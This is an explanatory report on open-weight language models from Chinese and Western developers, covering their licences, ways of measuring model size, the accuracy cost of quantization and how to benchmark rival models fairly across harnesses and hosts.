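# Open-weight AI models from Western and Chinese developers: which lead at each size, and whether releasing them is safe

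## What an open-weight release contains

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6, only through its developer's products, its programming interface (API) or hosts that the developer has approved. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM). Their Western rivals include Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, the French company Mistral and the American startup Reflection. By late 2026 the best of these models could write software and carry out long tasks on their own. This intensified the dispute among developers over who has the best model at a given size, and the dispute among researchers, companies and governments over whether anyone should publish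 a powerful model's weights, since people who mean harm can download them too.

### Weights, experts and precision

A language model is a long calculation that gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Software splits the text into tokens, turns them into numbers, and multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time. The finished model's knowledge and abilities depend on their values.

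A release consists mainly of very large files of numbers and a small configuration file that describes how the layers fit together. Developers often add code. When Meta published its model Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it also supplied routines for running the model on graphics chips and support for training it further, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Developers usually don't release the training data.

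Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is an example of a mixture of experts. In this design, many layers contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The figures here come from TrustList's *Ergo* (2026), an entry in a software directory. Ergo's router picks 8 of 256 experts, and every token also passes through one additional expert. Ergo has 1.1 trillion total parameters, which are all the weights a user must store to run it. Only 55 billion of these, or 5%, are active, meaning that they process any single token. This is more than the 3.5% of experts used (9 of 257) because the active weights include other parts of the network that every token uses. Such a model needs as much storage as a very large one but does only as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller one.

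Precision is the number of bits that store each weight. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, 1.1 trillion weights should take up about 2.2 terabytes, and Amazon's 16-bit files take up 2.22. The 8-bit version takes up 1.17 terabytes and the 4-bit version 626 gigabytes. Both are somewhat larger than exact halving would give, probably because the files also hold scaling factors and some weights at higher precision. Rounding the weights this coarsely saves memory but can reduce accuracy, so one version's score may not hold for another version of the same model.

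### What the user gains and the developer gives up

Amazon (2026) said it published Ergo's weights because customers had asked for more control, either by running the model on their own machines or by customising it with their own data. Customising usually means fine-tuning, which changes the weights by continuing the training on new examples. Users can also share the files, so the copy on Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their weights, is often only the first of many. For example, Unsloth, a third party, converted Meta's model into a format that suits desktop software and released it as *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

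Other companies can also rent the model out. Two days after Ergo's release, the price tracker *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers, one of which charged $0.90 per million input tokens, compared with Amazon's $1.00. Renting is the realistic way for most people to use the largest models. Even the 4-bit version of Ergo needs at least four or eight current data-centre graphics cards, depending on the type, according to *Amazon Ergo* (2026) from the German news site KIberblick. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run it themselves.

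A developer that serves a model through its own API can see and filter requests, close abusers' accounts, and change or retire the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Users can run Kimi K3 "without interacting with its maker", according to Interconnected. If Moonshot took down its page for the model, every existing copy would still work. This permanence matters a great deal in the debate over safety.

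Developers know this, and some prepare for it. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) quotes Meta's documentation for Muse Spark Open, according to which Meta gave the open version extra safety training because it would have to resist misuse without the filters that surround a hosted model. Meta also recommends that whoever deploys the model add their own filters. Such training may not last long after release. By 2 December, one day after Ergo's release, copies with the safeguards removed were already circulating on Hugging Face, according to KIberblick. Amazon's licence forbids this, but to enforce it Amazon would first have to find out who was using the copies.

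### Open weights and open source

Most open-weight models are not open source, although news reports and company announcements often call them that. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the standard definition of open-source software, which requires that anyone may use the program for any purpose, read its source code, change it and pass it on. A model's weights are a poor substitute for source code because nobody can reconstruct from them how the developer made the model. The OSI therefore wrote a separate definition for AI in 2024, which requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

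Few releases meet the OSI's standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the OSI asks for.

In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, under which a model is open source only if its developer publishes the weights, the training data and the code. Olmo 3, a reasoning model that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, meets this definition, so other researchers can trace what it learned from or repeat the training with changes. Lambert helped build the Olmo family and argues for this kind of openness, which may affect how he judges other developers' licences. He treats openness as a spectrum and puts NVIDIA's Nemotron models in the middle because NVIDIA publishes much, but not all, of the data behind them.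 At the least open end are Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Muse, which users can run and alter but not rebuild. Outsiders also have no direct way to check whether these models were trained on questions from public tests.

### The licences

Weights that anyone can download still come with a licence. The simplest are two old software licences, MIT and Apache 2.0. Under MIT, users may run, change, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the copyright notice with it. Apache 2.0 is about as permissive and adds an explicit grant of patent rights. Lambert lists DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 under MIT, and Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. NVIDIA (2026) wrote its own agreement with similar terms, under which it allows commercial use and derivative models and makes no claim on what a model produces.

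Developers of several of the largest recent models have moved away from this, as Moonshot's licences show. In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added condition, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. Willison (2026) points out that Moonshot no longer calls its licence a modified MIT licence for Kimi K3, released a year later, and that large companies selling access to the model now need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Meta, Z.ai and Amazon have also each written custom terms.

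| Model | Who needs the developer's consent | Branding duty | Rules on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Firms that host it for others, above $20 million revenue a year | "Kimi K3" on screen above 100 million users or $20 million a month | Lambert lists none |
| Muse Spark Open | Firms above $20 million revenue (accounts of the period differ) | "Built with Muse" | Acceptable-use policy |
| GLM-5.3 | Firms that host it for others, above $10 billion revenue in any twelve months | None | None beyond a security review for those firms |
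| Amazon Ergo | Firms that host it for others, above $20 million revenue in twelve months | None | Acceptable-use policy |

The revenue thresholds mostly concern companies that resell a model. A business that uses Ergo to run a support chat in its own software owes Amazon nothing. For a host, the threshold applies to the whole corporate group's revenue, however little of it comes from the model. Interconnected calls Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform exceeds it. Moonshot presumably intended this, since it has been seeking a share of revenue from the big American cloud companies. The Chinese firm Chinasoft International said in July that it had signed such a deal, Outlook Business reports.

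Z.ai set its threshold five hundred times higher, at $10 billion. Hosting companies above it must instead pass a security review before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The rule gives Z.ai a good deal of discretion over a handful of very large firms and hardly affects anyone else.

Meta's terms are the most restrictive of the four. Besides the branding requirement and the acceptable-use policy, Lambert reads them as covering the model's outputs and any derivative models, which leaves it unclear whether a company can safely train its own model on text from Muse Spark Open. In mid-October he gave the revenue threshold as $20 million a month, but his lecture slides a few days later gave it as $20 million for hosting services, with no period. Amazon's licence for Ergo doesn't address outputs. Its use policy bans fraud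 and hacking, among other things, and requires human oversight where the model influences credit, medical, employment or legal decisions. KIberblick notes that Amazon says it did not design or test Ergo for the uses that EU law classes as high-risk.

No court is known to have ruled on any of the four custom licences. Lambert says that much of this licensing has never been tested in court, and that Meta's terms in particular are unproven there. He also says that almost nobody complies with the branding clauses, and he expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. The revenue clauses may be more enforceable, because a cloud company with a legal department and public prices is easier to hold to a contract than an anonymous user with a downloaded copy.

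### From LLaMA to Ergo

The current line of open-weight language models begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. In the timeline of key releases that Lambert showed at Harvard, the first five entries are all from Meta or Mistral: LLaMA, Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Mixtral (a mixture-of-experts model from December 2023) and Llama 3. The first Chinese entry is DeepSeek V2, from May 2024. Meta released Llama 3.1 that July, and its largest version had 405 billion parameters.

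Of the eleven entries after Llama 3.1 on the list, ten are Chinese. They include DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, released in January 2025. Qwen3, MiniMax-M1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 followed within seven months of R1. The list reflects one researcher's judgment of what mattered, but if the lead passed to Chinese developers at a particular time, the winter of 2024–25 is the best candidate.

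The exception among the eleven is gpt-oss, released in August 2025, which was OpenAI's first open language model since GPT-2 more than five years earlier. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open-sourcing its models, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*. A year after gpt-oss came out, Chinese models still led on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Mozilla counts seven of those eight as Chinese. These figures cover only OpenRouter's own traffic, so they are weak evidence of which models companies run in-house.

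The gap between Western and Chinese open-weight models began to narrow in October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active, in the same week that Reflection presented its first model, Beam. Lambert wrote that without those two, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He judged that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had roughly halved. Ergo followed on 1 December. It beat Meta's model on all seven coding tests that Amazon reported and Moonshot's newest model on four, though three of those four were Amazon's internal tests.

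### When a model counts as released

Moonshot announced its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 but didn't release the weights until 4 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day. For those twelve days, people could use the model only through Moonshot's apps and API. It was in practice a closed model, because nobody outside Moonshot could run it on their own hardware or fine-tune it, and the company could still have decided not to release the weights. A ranking of open-weight models from the end of October would have been wrong to put K3.1 Pro first, however good it was.

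Moonshot had done the same with Kimi K3, which appeared on its platform on 16 July, eleven days before the weights. Z.ai had a different reason to wait. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned on 14 August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Writers do not all use "release" for the same event. Lambert dates Kimi K3 by its debut on Moonshot's platform, and his date for GLM-5.3, 18 August, matches neither the announcement nor the end of a two-week delay.

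Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by a little over four months. Counting K3.1 Pro from its announcement, rather than from the release of its weights two weeks later, would cut that figure by roughly a tenth. Sometimes the wait for weights is open-ended. In mid-October, Mistral Large 4 had a published score on a widely used index but no downloadable weights, and Mozilla's chart of the leading models has a separate colour for weights that a developer has promised but not yet released.

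The released files may also differ from the model that earned the first scores. Meta released Muse Spark Open after moving its hosted service to Muse Spark 1.3, and some observers suspected that safety training had damaged the open version. Lambert thinks it far more likely that Meta started from the older Muse Spark 1.2, in which case the extra training would have lowered the model's score on the index by about one point.

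## What "size" means when models are compared

"Best for its size" can mean several things because there is more than one way to measure a model's size. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, all of which must be stored, but it uses only 55 billion of them to compute each token. A developer can quote whichever figure makes its model look better in a comparison.

### Five measures of size

A model's total parameters largely determine how much memory it needs, and so whether a user can run it. Precision also matters, because a model needs about four times as much memory at 16 bits per weight as at 4. Someone with one desktop machine or graphics card should compare models by the memory needed at the precision they will use.

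The number of active parameters determines the computation per token. Each active weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so *Inference economics of language models* (2025) counts two operations per active parameter. For Ergo this is 110 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same total size would need 2.2 trillion, because it uses every weight for every token. The active parameter count suits researchers who compare training methods, since the computation needed for training also depends on it.

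| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Muse Spark Open | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.8T | 1.1T | 816B | 550B |
| Active parameters | 104B | 55B | 42B | 55B |
| Weights alone at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 550 GB | 408 GB | 275 GB |
| Operations per token | 208 billion | 110 billion | 84 billion | 110 billion |
| Dense equivalent by the square-root rule (below) | 540B | 246B | 185B | 174B |

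Active parameters are a good guide to speed only when a model serves one user at a time. The hardware has to read the active weights from memory for each new token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Meta runs Muse Spark Open on two Mac Studios that can each read 1.2 terabytes a second. At 8 bits, the 42 billion active weights take up 42 GB, so if the machines work in turn, they could generate at most about 29 tokens a second, compared with about 1.5 for a dense model of 816 billion parameters.

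A company that hosts a model for many customers processes their requests in batches, and different tokens use different experts. If experts are assigned at random, *Inference economics of language models* gives the expected number in use as n × (1 − (1 − 1/s)^b), where n is the number of experts, s is n divided by the number that each token uses, and b is the number of tokens in the batch. For Ergo, n is 256 and s is 32. One token uses 8 experts, a batch of 32 uses about 163, and a batch of 100 uses about 245, nearly all of them. This helps explain a rule from the research group Epoch AI that a mixture of experts is cheaper to run than a dense model with the same total parameters but more expensive than one with the same active parameters.

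*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared two small Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, while Qwen3-4B is dense and uses all 4 billion. A ranking by active parameters would list Qwen3-30B-A3B as the smaller model, but it occupied about 70 GB of graphics memory, compared with about 17 GB for Qwen3-4B. It was also slower, at 4,618 tokens a second against 12,767, and scored only 1.2 points higher on GSM8K, a school mathematics test on which both models exceeded 92%.

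People who rent a model care more about the cost and time of a finished task. On its internal coding test, Amazon reports an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task for Ergo, against 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi does almost twice as much arithmetic per token but costs only 12% more per task, because the bill also depends on the host's prices and on how many tokens the model needs. Models of the same size can also differ a lot in how many steps they take to finish a task. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), Qwen 3.8 made a median of 8 tool calls per task, while other dense models with 27 billion parameters made 13 to 15. But cost and time per task change with every price cut and every new set of tasks.

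### How much memory a model needs

The weights take up (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) bytes. This formula matches the size of Ergo's 16-bit files almost exactly. At 4 bits it gives 550 GB, but Amazon's files take up 626 GB, 14% more.

According to TrustList's *Ergo launch*, the 4-bit files use a format called MXFP4, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 weights. This adds a quarter of a bit per weight, bringing the total to about 590 GB. The remaining 36 GB could be explained by Amazon leaving about 25 billion weights at 16 bits, and the same calculation on the 8-bit files gives nearly the same number. Judging by its total and active counts, Ergo has roughly 21 billion weights outside the experts that its router chooses among. Amazon therefore probably compressed the experts and kept most of the other weights at 16 bits.

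The gap can be wider. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model designs, cites about 330 GiB for the 4-bit version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. A GiB is 7% larger than a GB, so this is about 354 GB, or 29% more than the 275 GB that its parameters alone would take at 4 bits each.

A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. For every token, each attention layer (a layer that relates a token to earlier ones) stores two lists of numbers, the keys and the values, to avoid recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, grows in proportion to the length of the text. A hypothetical model with 60 attention layers and lists of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each would need 2 × 60 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 246 kilobytes, per token. At Ergo's limit of 1,048,576 tokens, this comes to 258 GB, and each user with a text of that length would need a separate cache.

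NitpickLawyer, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, suggests allowing 20–50% more memory than the weights take up. That is reasonable for ordinary use, but no fixed percentage suits both a short question and a million-token one. The extra memory needed also depends on the model's design. Of Nemotron 3 Ultra's 108 layers, 48 are Mamba-2 layers, which keep a fixed amount of data however long the text is, and another 48 are expert layers, which keep none. That leaves at most 12 layers that would need a growing cache. Muse Spark Open's weights take up 816 GB at 8 bits, so two Mac Studios with 512 GB each would have about 200 GB left for the context and everything else.

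### The square-root rule

The most popular way to put dense models and mixtures of experts on the same scale is the square-root rule, under which a mixture of experts performs about as well as a dense model with √(total × active) parameters. For Ergo this is √(1,100 × 55), or about 246 billion.

The rule probably comes from a talk that Albert Jiang of Mistral gave at Stanford in 2024, which Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2024) summarises. Jiang was explaining Mixtral, whose router picks two of eight experts, a far less sparse design than Ergo's. Researchers have since used versions of the rule without testing it. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) discounts only the experts, multiplying their parameter count by the square root of the fraction in use, and counts everything else in full. This version puts Ergo's size at about 212 billion parameters.

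Both total and active parameters matter when comparing mixture-of-experts models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested how many obscure facts models know. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explained 41%. Ranking these models by active parameters alone would therefore miss much of the difference between them.

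The rule's predictions are often poor. It predicts that Qwen3-30B-A3B will perform like a dense model with 9.5 billion parameters, but Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, noted that Qwen's dense 32-billion-parameter model was only slightly better. The rule can also overestimate. It gives 35 billion for Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, which suprjami, another Hacker News commenter, described as "neck and neck" with a dense 27B model. These are informal comparisons of a few benchmark scores, and the models may differ in training.

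Controlled experiments reveal a more basic problem with the square-root rule. *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs* (2025) found that a mixture of experts can beat a dense model with the same total parameters, training computation and data. This should be impossible under the rule, which always gives a mixture of experts a dense-equivalent size below its total. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), which drew on more than 280 experiments, likewise found that mixtures of experts can use memory more efficiently than dense models. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that each total size has a best number of active parameters, but the rule's estimate keeps rising as active parameters are added.

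No better formula has replaced it. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained over 300 models to measure how much computation a mixture of experts saves compared with an equivalent dense model. They called it "an unresolved problem" to predict capacity from design choices such as the share of experts in use and how finely the developer divides them.

Any dense equivalent is very sensitive to small differences in quality. *The qs Inequality* (2026) calculates it from the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In dense models, loss falls roughly as size to the power of −0.076, so equivalent size varies as loss to the power of about −13. A 1% lower loss corresponds to a dense model 14% larger, and a 5% lower loss to one almost twice as large. The rule is good enough for a rough guess at a model's class, but not for deciding a close ranking.

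### The size frontier

A size frontier doesn't require a conversion. Given one measure of size and one set of scores, a model is on the frontier if no other model in the set that is the same size or smaller scores higher. If a model is off the frontier, its developer can't call it the best for its size on that measure.

The table applies this to four models listed in September 2026 in *Artifacts Hub*, a directory from Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. The scores, all from the same day's listing, are from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests.

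| Model | Total | Active | Score | On the frontier by total? | On the frontier by active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B (IBM) | 30B | 30B if dense | 16.5 | Yes | No, if dense |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | 125B | Not listed | 45.6 | Yes | Only if below 18B |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 320B | 18B | 46.2 | Yes | Yes |
| K2-Horizon (IFM) | 375B | 23B | 37.8 | No | No |

K2-Horizon is off the frontier by both total and active parameters, because GLM-5.3-Flash has fewer of each and scores 8.4 points higher. Granite is on the frontier by total parameters only because it is the smallest of the four models. It scores far lower than GLM-5.3-Flash, and if it is dense, it also uses more parameters per token, so it is not on the frontier by active parameters.

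The opposite result is just as possible. If someone had released a dense 30-billion-parameter model that scored 47, GLM-5.3-Flash would have dropped off the frontier by total parameters but stayed on it by active parameters, because it has only 18 billion active. The two Qwen3.5 models that suprjami compared are close to a real example. The 122B model has 10 billion active parameters and the dense model has 27 billion, so the dense model could not displace it from the frontier by active parameters. By total parameters, the dense model would displace it with a lead of a tenth of a point.

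That sensitivity is a weakness of the method. GLM-5.3-Flash is on the frontier by total parameters because it leads a model well under half its size by 0.6 points. A buyer with limited hardware memory would be sensible to choose the smaller model.

### Capability density

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposed "capability density" as a measure of how much ability a developer gets out of each parameter. A model's capability density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach the same score, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 12 ÷ 4 = 3.

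To find f, the researchers trained six small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a curve that predicts loss from size and training data. Models this small mostly score close to chance on benchmarks, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to fit a second, S-shaped curve that predicts score from loss. They can then convert any score into a loss, and that loss into an equivalent size, by using both curves in reverse with training data fixed at one trillion tokens.

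"Densing Law of LLMs" measures a model's density, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. The paper covers 29 open base models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The highest density at each date, ρ, followed ln(ρ) = At + B, with t in days and A about 0.0073, so it doubled about every 95 days (ln(2) ÷ 0.0073). The paper's summary rounds A to 0.007 and gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. Doubling every 3.3 months would let a model match the best of a year earlier with about a twelfth of the parameters.

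Xiao and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference model, and developers may have trained on the test questions, which would inflate density. They also left out fine-tuned models and suggest that future versions should count the computation a model uses to answer, since reasoning models improve by writing more. The models of 2026 raise another problem, because N is ambiguous for a mixture of experts. Ergo's density is 20 times higher if N is the number of active parameters rather than the total.

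Li tested whether the law also holds for factual knowledge. A developer can find a more compact way to teach reasoning, but the founding year of an obscure museum can't be worked out and has to be stored in the weights. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If density in factual knowledge had doubled every 3.5 months, the law's rate by a later estimate, scores at a fixed size would have risen by 1.29 points a month. They rose by 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of science reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size.

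Xiao and colleagues tracked the densest model at each date, while Li tracked the average one, but this is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. A small new model that matches a much larger old one at mathematics probably still stores fewer facts, which matters most to people who use it without a search tool.

### What lower precision costs in accuracy

All these comparisons assume that a model's score holds at the precision the user runs, as it usually does at 8 bits. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that 8-bit versions mostly stayed within 2.5% of full-precision accuracy. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), most losses at 8 or 4 bits were between 1% and 4%, but Microsoft's small Phi-2 lost 17% on a test of film reviews.

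An 8-bit copy also isn't quite the same model. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) first measured how many of a model's decisions changed when the researchers only restarted the software. Both 8-bit versions changed more decisions than the restart did, though the changes weren't always for the worse.

At 4 bits, the results depend more on the model and the task. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reported a loss of 1.36 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with the best available method, but found 3 bits risky. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-30B mostly lost less than 4 points on reasoning tasks at 4 bits, while Qwen3-4B lost much more on a competition mathematics test. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, so a developer who reported only those could miss the damage. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context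 tasks?* (2025) similarly argues that the usual academic benchmarks may not reflect long-form reasoning or work in several languages.

Small studies can't show much about how rounding affects a model's scores. In the data-engineering study, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16 bits. At another size, the 4-bit version scored 8 points higher than the original, which is more likely noise than a benefit of rounding.

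For a fixed amount of memory, a large model at low precision usually performs better than a smaller one at high precision. In the same study, the 9B model at 4 bits needed about 6.5 GB and was faster and more accurate than a 4B model at 16 bits, while using less memory. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) let models attempt each problem up to 50 times, with a checker to confirm correct answers. Conventional 4-bit and 8-bit versions needed 2.7 to 3.6 times less memory for their weights, and their results changed by at most 3.1 points. Switching to a smaller model could make some problems impossible to solve.

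*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* found more mixed results. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits scored 5.0 to 6.4 points higher than a smaller model from the same family at 8 bits on the harder half of the tasks, but 0.6 to 1.2 points lower on the easier half. The researchers chose that split after seeing the results, and the two models differed too much in memory use for the test they had planned.

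Most of this evidence comes from models with about 30 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models generally tolerate rounding better, so Ergo may lose little at 4 bits, but confirming that would require testing the 626 GB version. Lower precision can also make a reasoning model write more before it answers, according to *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, so longer and more expensive tasks may offset some of the memory savings.

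## How to test rival models on equal terms

A model's score depends on its weights, the tasks, the software around the model (the harness), how long it may work on each task and whose computers run it. To compare models fairly, a tester chooses tasks that resemble the intended use and gives every model the same harness, tools, reasoning effort and token limit. The tester also runs each task several times and reports cost and time along with the score. A mistake at any of these steps can shift a score by more than the few points that often separate leading models.

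### Choosing the tasks

The best model for one kind of work may not be the best for another. In the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla, Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of website code and almost tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks in a computer terminal, but it was well behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in professional office work. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, publishes separate indexes for several professions. Its finance index gives 30% of the weight to long tasks such as building a spreadsheet, and 25% to business knowledge. A company can also build its own test from past jobs if someone can reliably judge whether an answer is right.

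The tasks also have to suit the models' level. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a test to an instrument that is sensitive only within a certain range. Scores bunch together near the top if the tasks are too easy and near the bottom if they are too hard. Artificial Analysis dropped the science test GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026 because the best models had nearly mastered it. Other tests are too hard for smaller models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis (2026) tried scored under 10%. Such a test can separate the largest models, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two that run on a laptop.

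### The harness and the machine

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and limits during a test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Even a smaller effect can reverse a ranking. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 80.5% in Terminus 2, a neutral one. GPT-5.5 scored 83.2% in OpenAI's harness, which is below Fable 5's first score but above its second. All three scores have margins of error of more than two points either way.

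Running every model in the same harness is the better way to compare them. Running each model in its developer's harness is closer to what customers get, but it compares products rather than models, and developers can tune a harness to the test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors report both scores. Results are hard to compare when a table mixes the two approaches. *Why Kimi K3's Launch-Week Scores Need a Portability Audit* points out that on one spreadsheet test in Moonshot's launch results for Kimi K3, Kimi and Fable 5 ran in Claude Code while GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex.

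Using the same harness for every model isn't automatically fair either. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through the company's own programming interface than through the standard format most testers use. The standard format probably dropped reasoning from earlier turns that the model needed. Testers can often spot this kind of fault by checking the logs for failed tool calls or runs that stop long before the task is finished.

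When a model has to run programs, its score also depends on the machine. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in six configurations, from strict memory and processor limits to none, and kept everything else the same. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly reduced crashes, and most of the tasks that no longer crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6, so the extra memory was letting the model solve tasks it otherwise couldn't. On one statistics task, some models started by installing large software packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed very little memory.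 Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

Terminal-Bench has since set its time limits the same way. Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours so that the best models rarely run out of time.

### Reasoning effort and token limits

Most current models are reasoning models with a setting that controls how much effort they spend on a problem. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its Intelligence Index at low effort, at $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, at $10.04 per task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 29 points between the two settings, and GPT-6.1 Sol gained 20. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, which is 11 points above Opus 5.5 at low effort and 12 points below it at maximum effort.

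Running rival models at settings with the same name doesn't put them on equal terms, because one developer's "medium" may use several times as many tokens as another's. The number of levels also varies, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has only three. A tester can instead run every model at its maximum setting to measure the best it can do, or adjust the settings until the models cost about the same per task. Matching costs is more useful to most buyers, but it takes more work because the tester has to try several settings first.

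A model set to high effort can still score poorly if it reaches a token limit before it finishes. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes hit the output limit before it finished. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI, and some hosts allow fewer. Automatic grading counts a cut-off answer as wrong, so the tester should report how many answers the limit cut short. Artificial Analysis lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows, which avoids most cut-offs but gives the models unequal token limits.

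### One set of weights, several hosts

Hosts don't all run an open-weight model equally well. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or incomplete answers, some rejected requests because of rate limits, and some allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. For gpt-oss, one route to Amazon's service dropped the effort setting, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do, so the gaps partly reflect the hosts' reliability. Newer models fared worse than established ones, which is a problem because people most want scores in the first days after a release.

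Moonshot AI built a tool to detect such faults. The first version, described in *K2 Vendor Verifier*, sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures schema accuracy, which is the share of tool calls whose format is valid, and F1, which shows whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does at Moonshot. F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made.

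The table gives some of the results for Kimi K2 0905 on 15 November 2025. When Moonshot compared its own service with itself, the F1 averaged only 84%, because the model's choices are partly random. Moonshot therefore accepted any F1 above 80%.

| Host or software | Tool calls made | Valid format | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | 80% or more |
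| Together | 1,266 | 71.96% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

On Together, the model called tools at about the right times but got the format wrong in more than a quarter of cases. On Groq, its calls were all valid, but it too often made different choices about when to call a tool. An agent would do worse on either host, and a user who saw only the final score might blame the model rather than the host.

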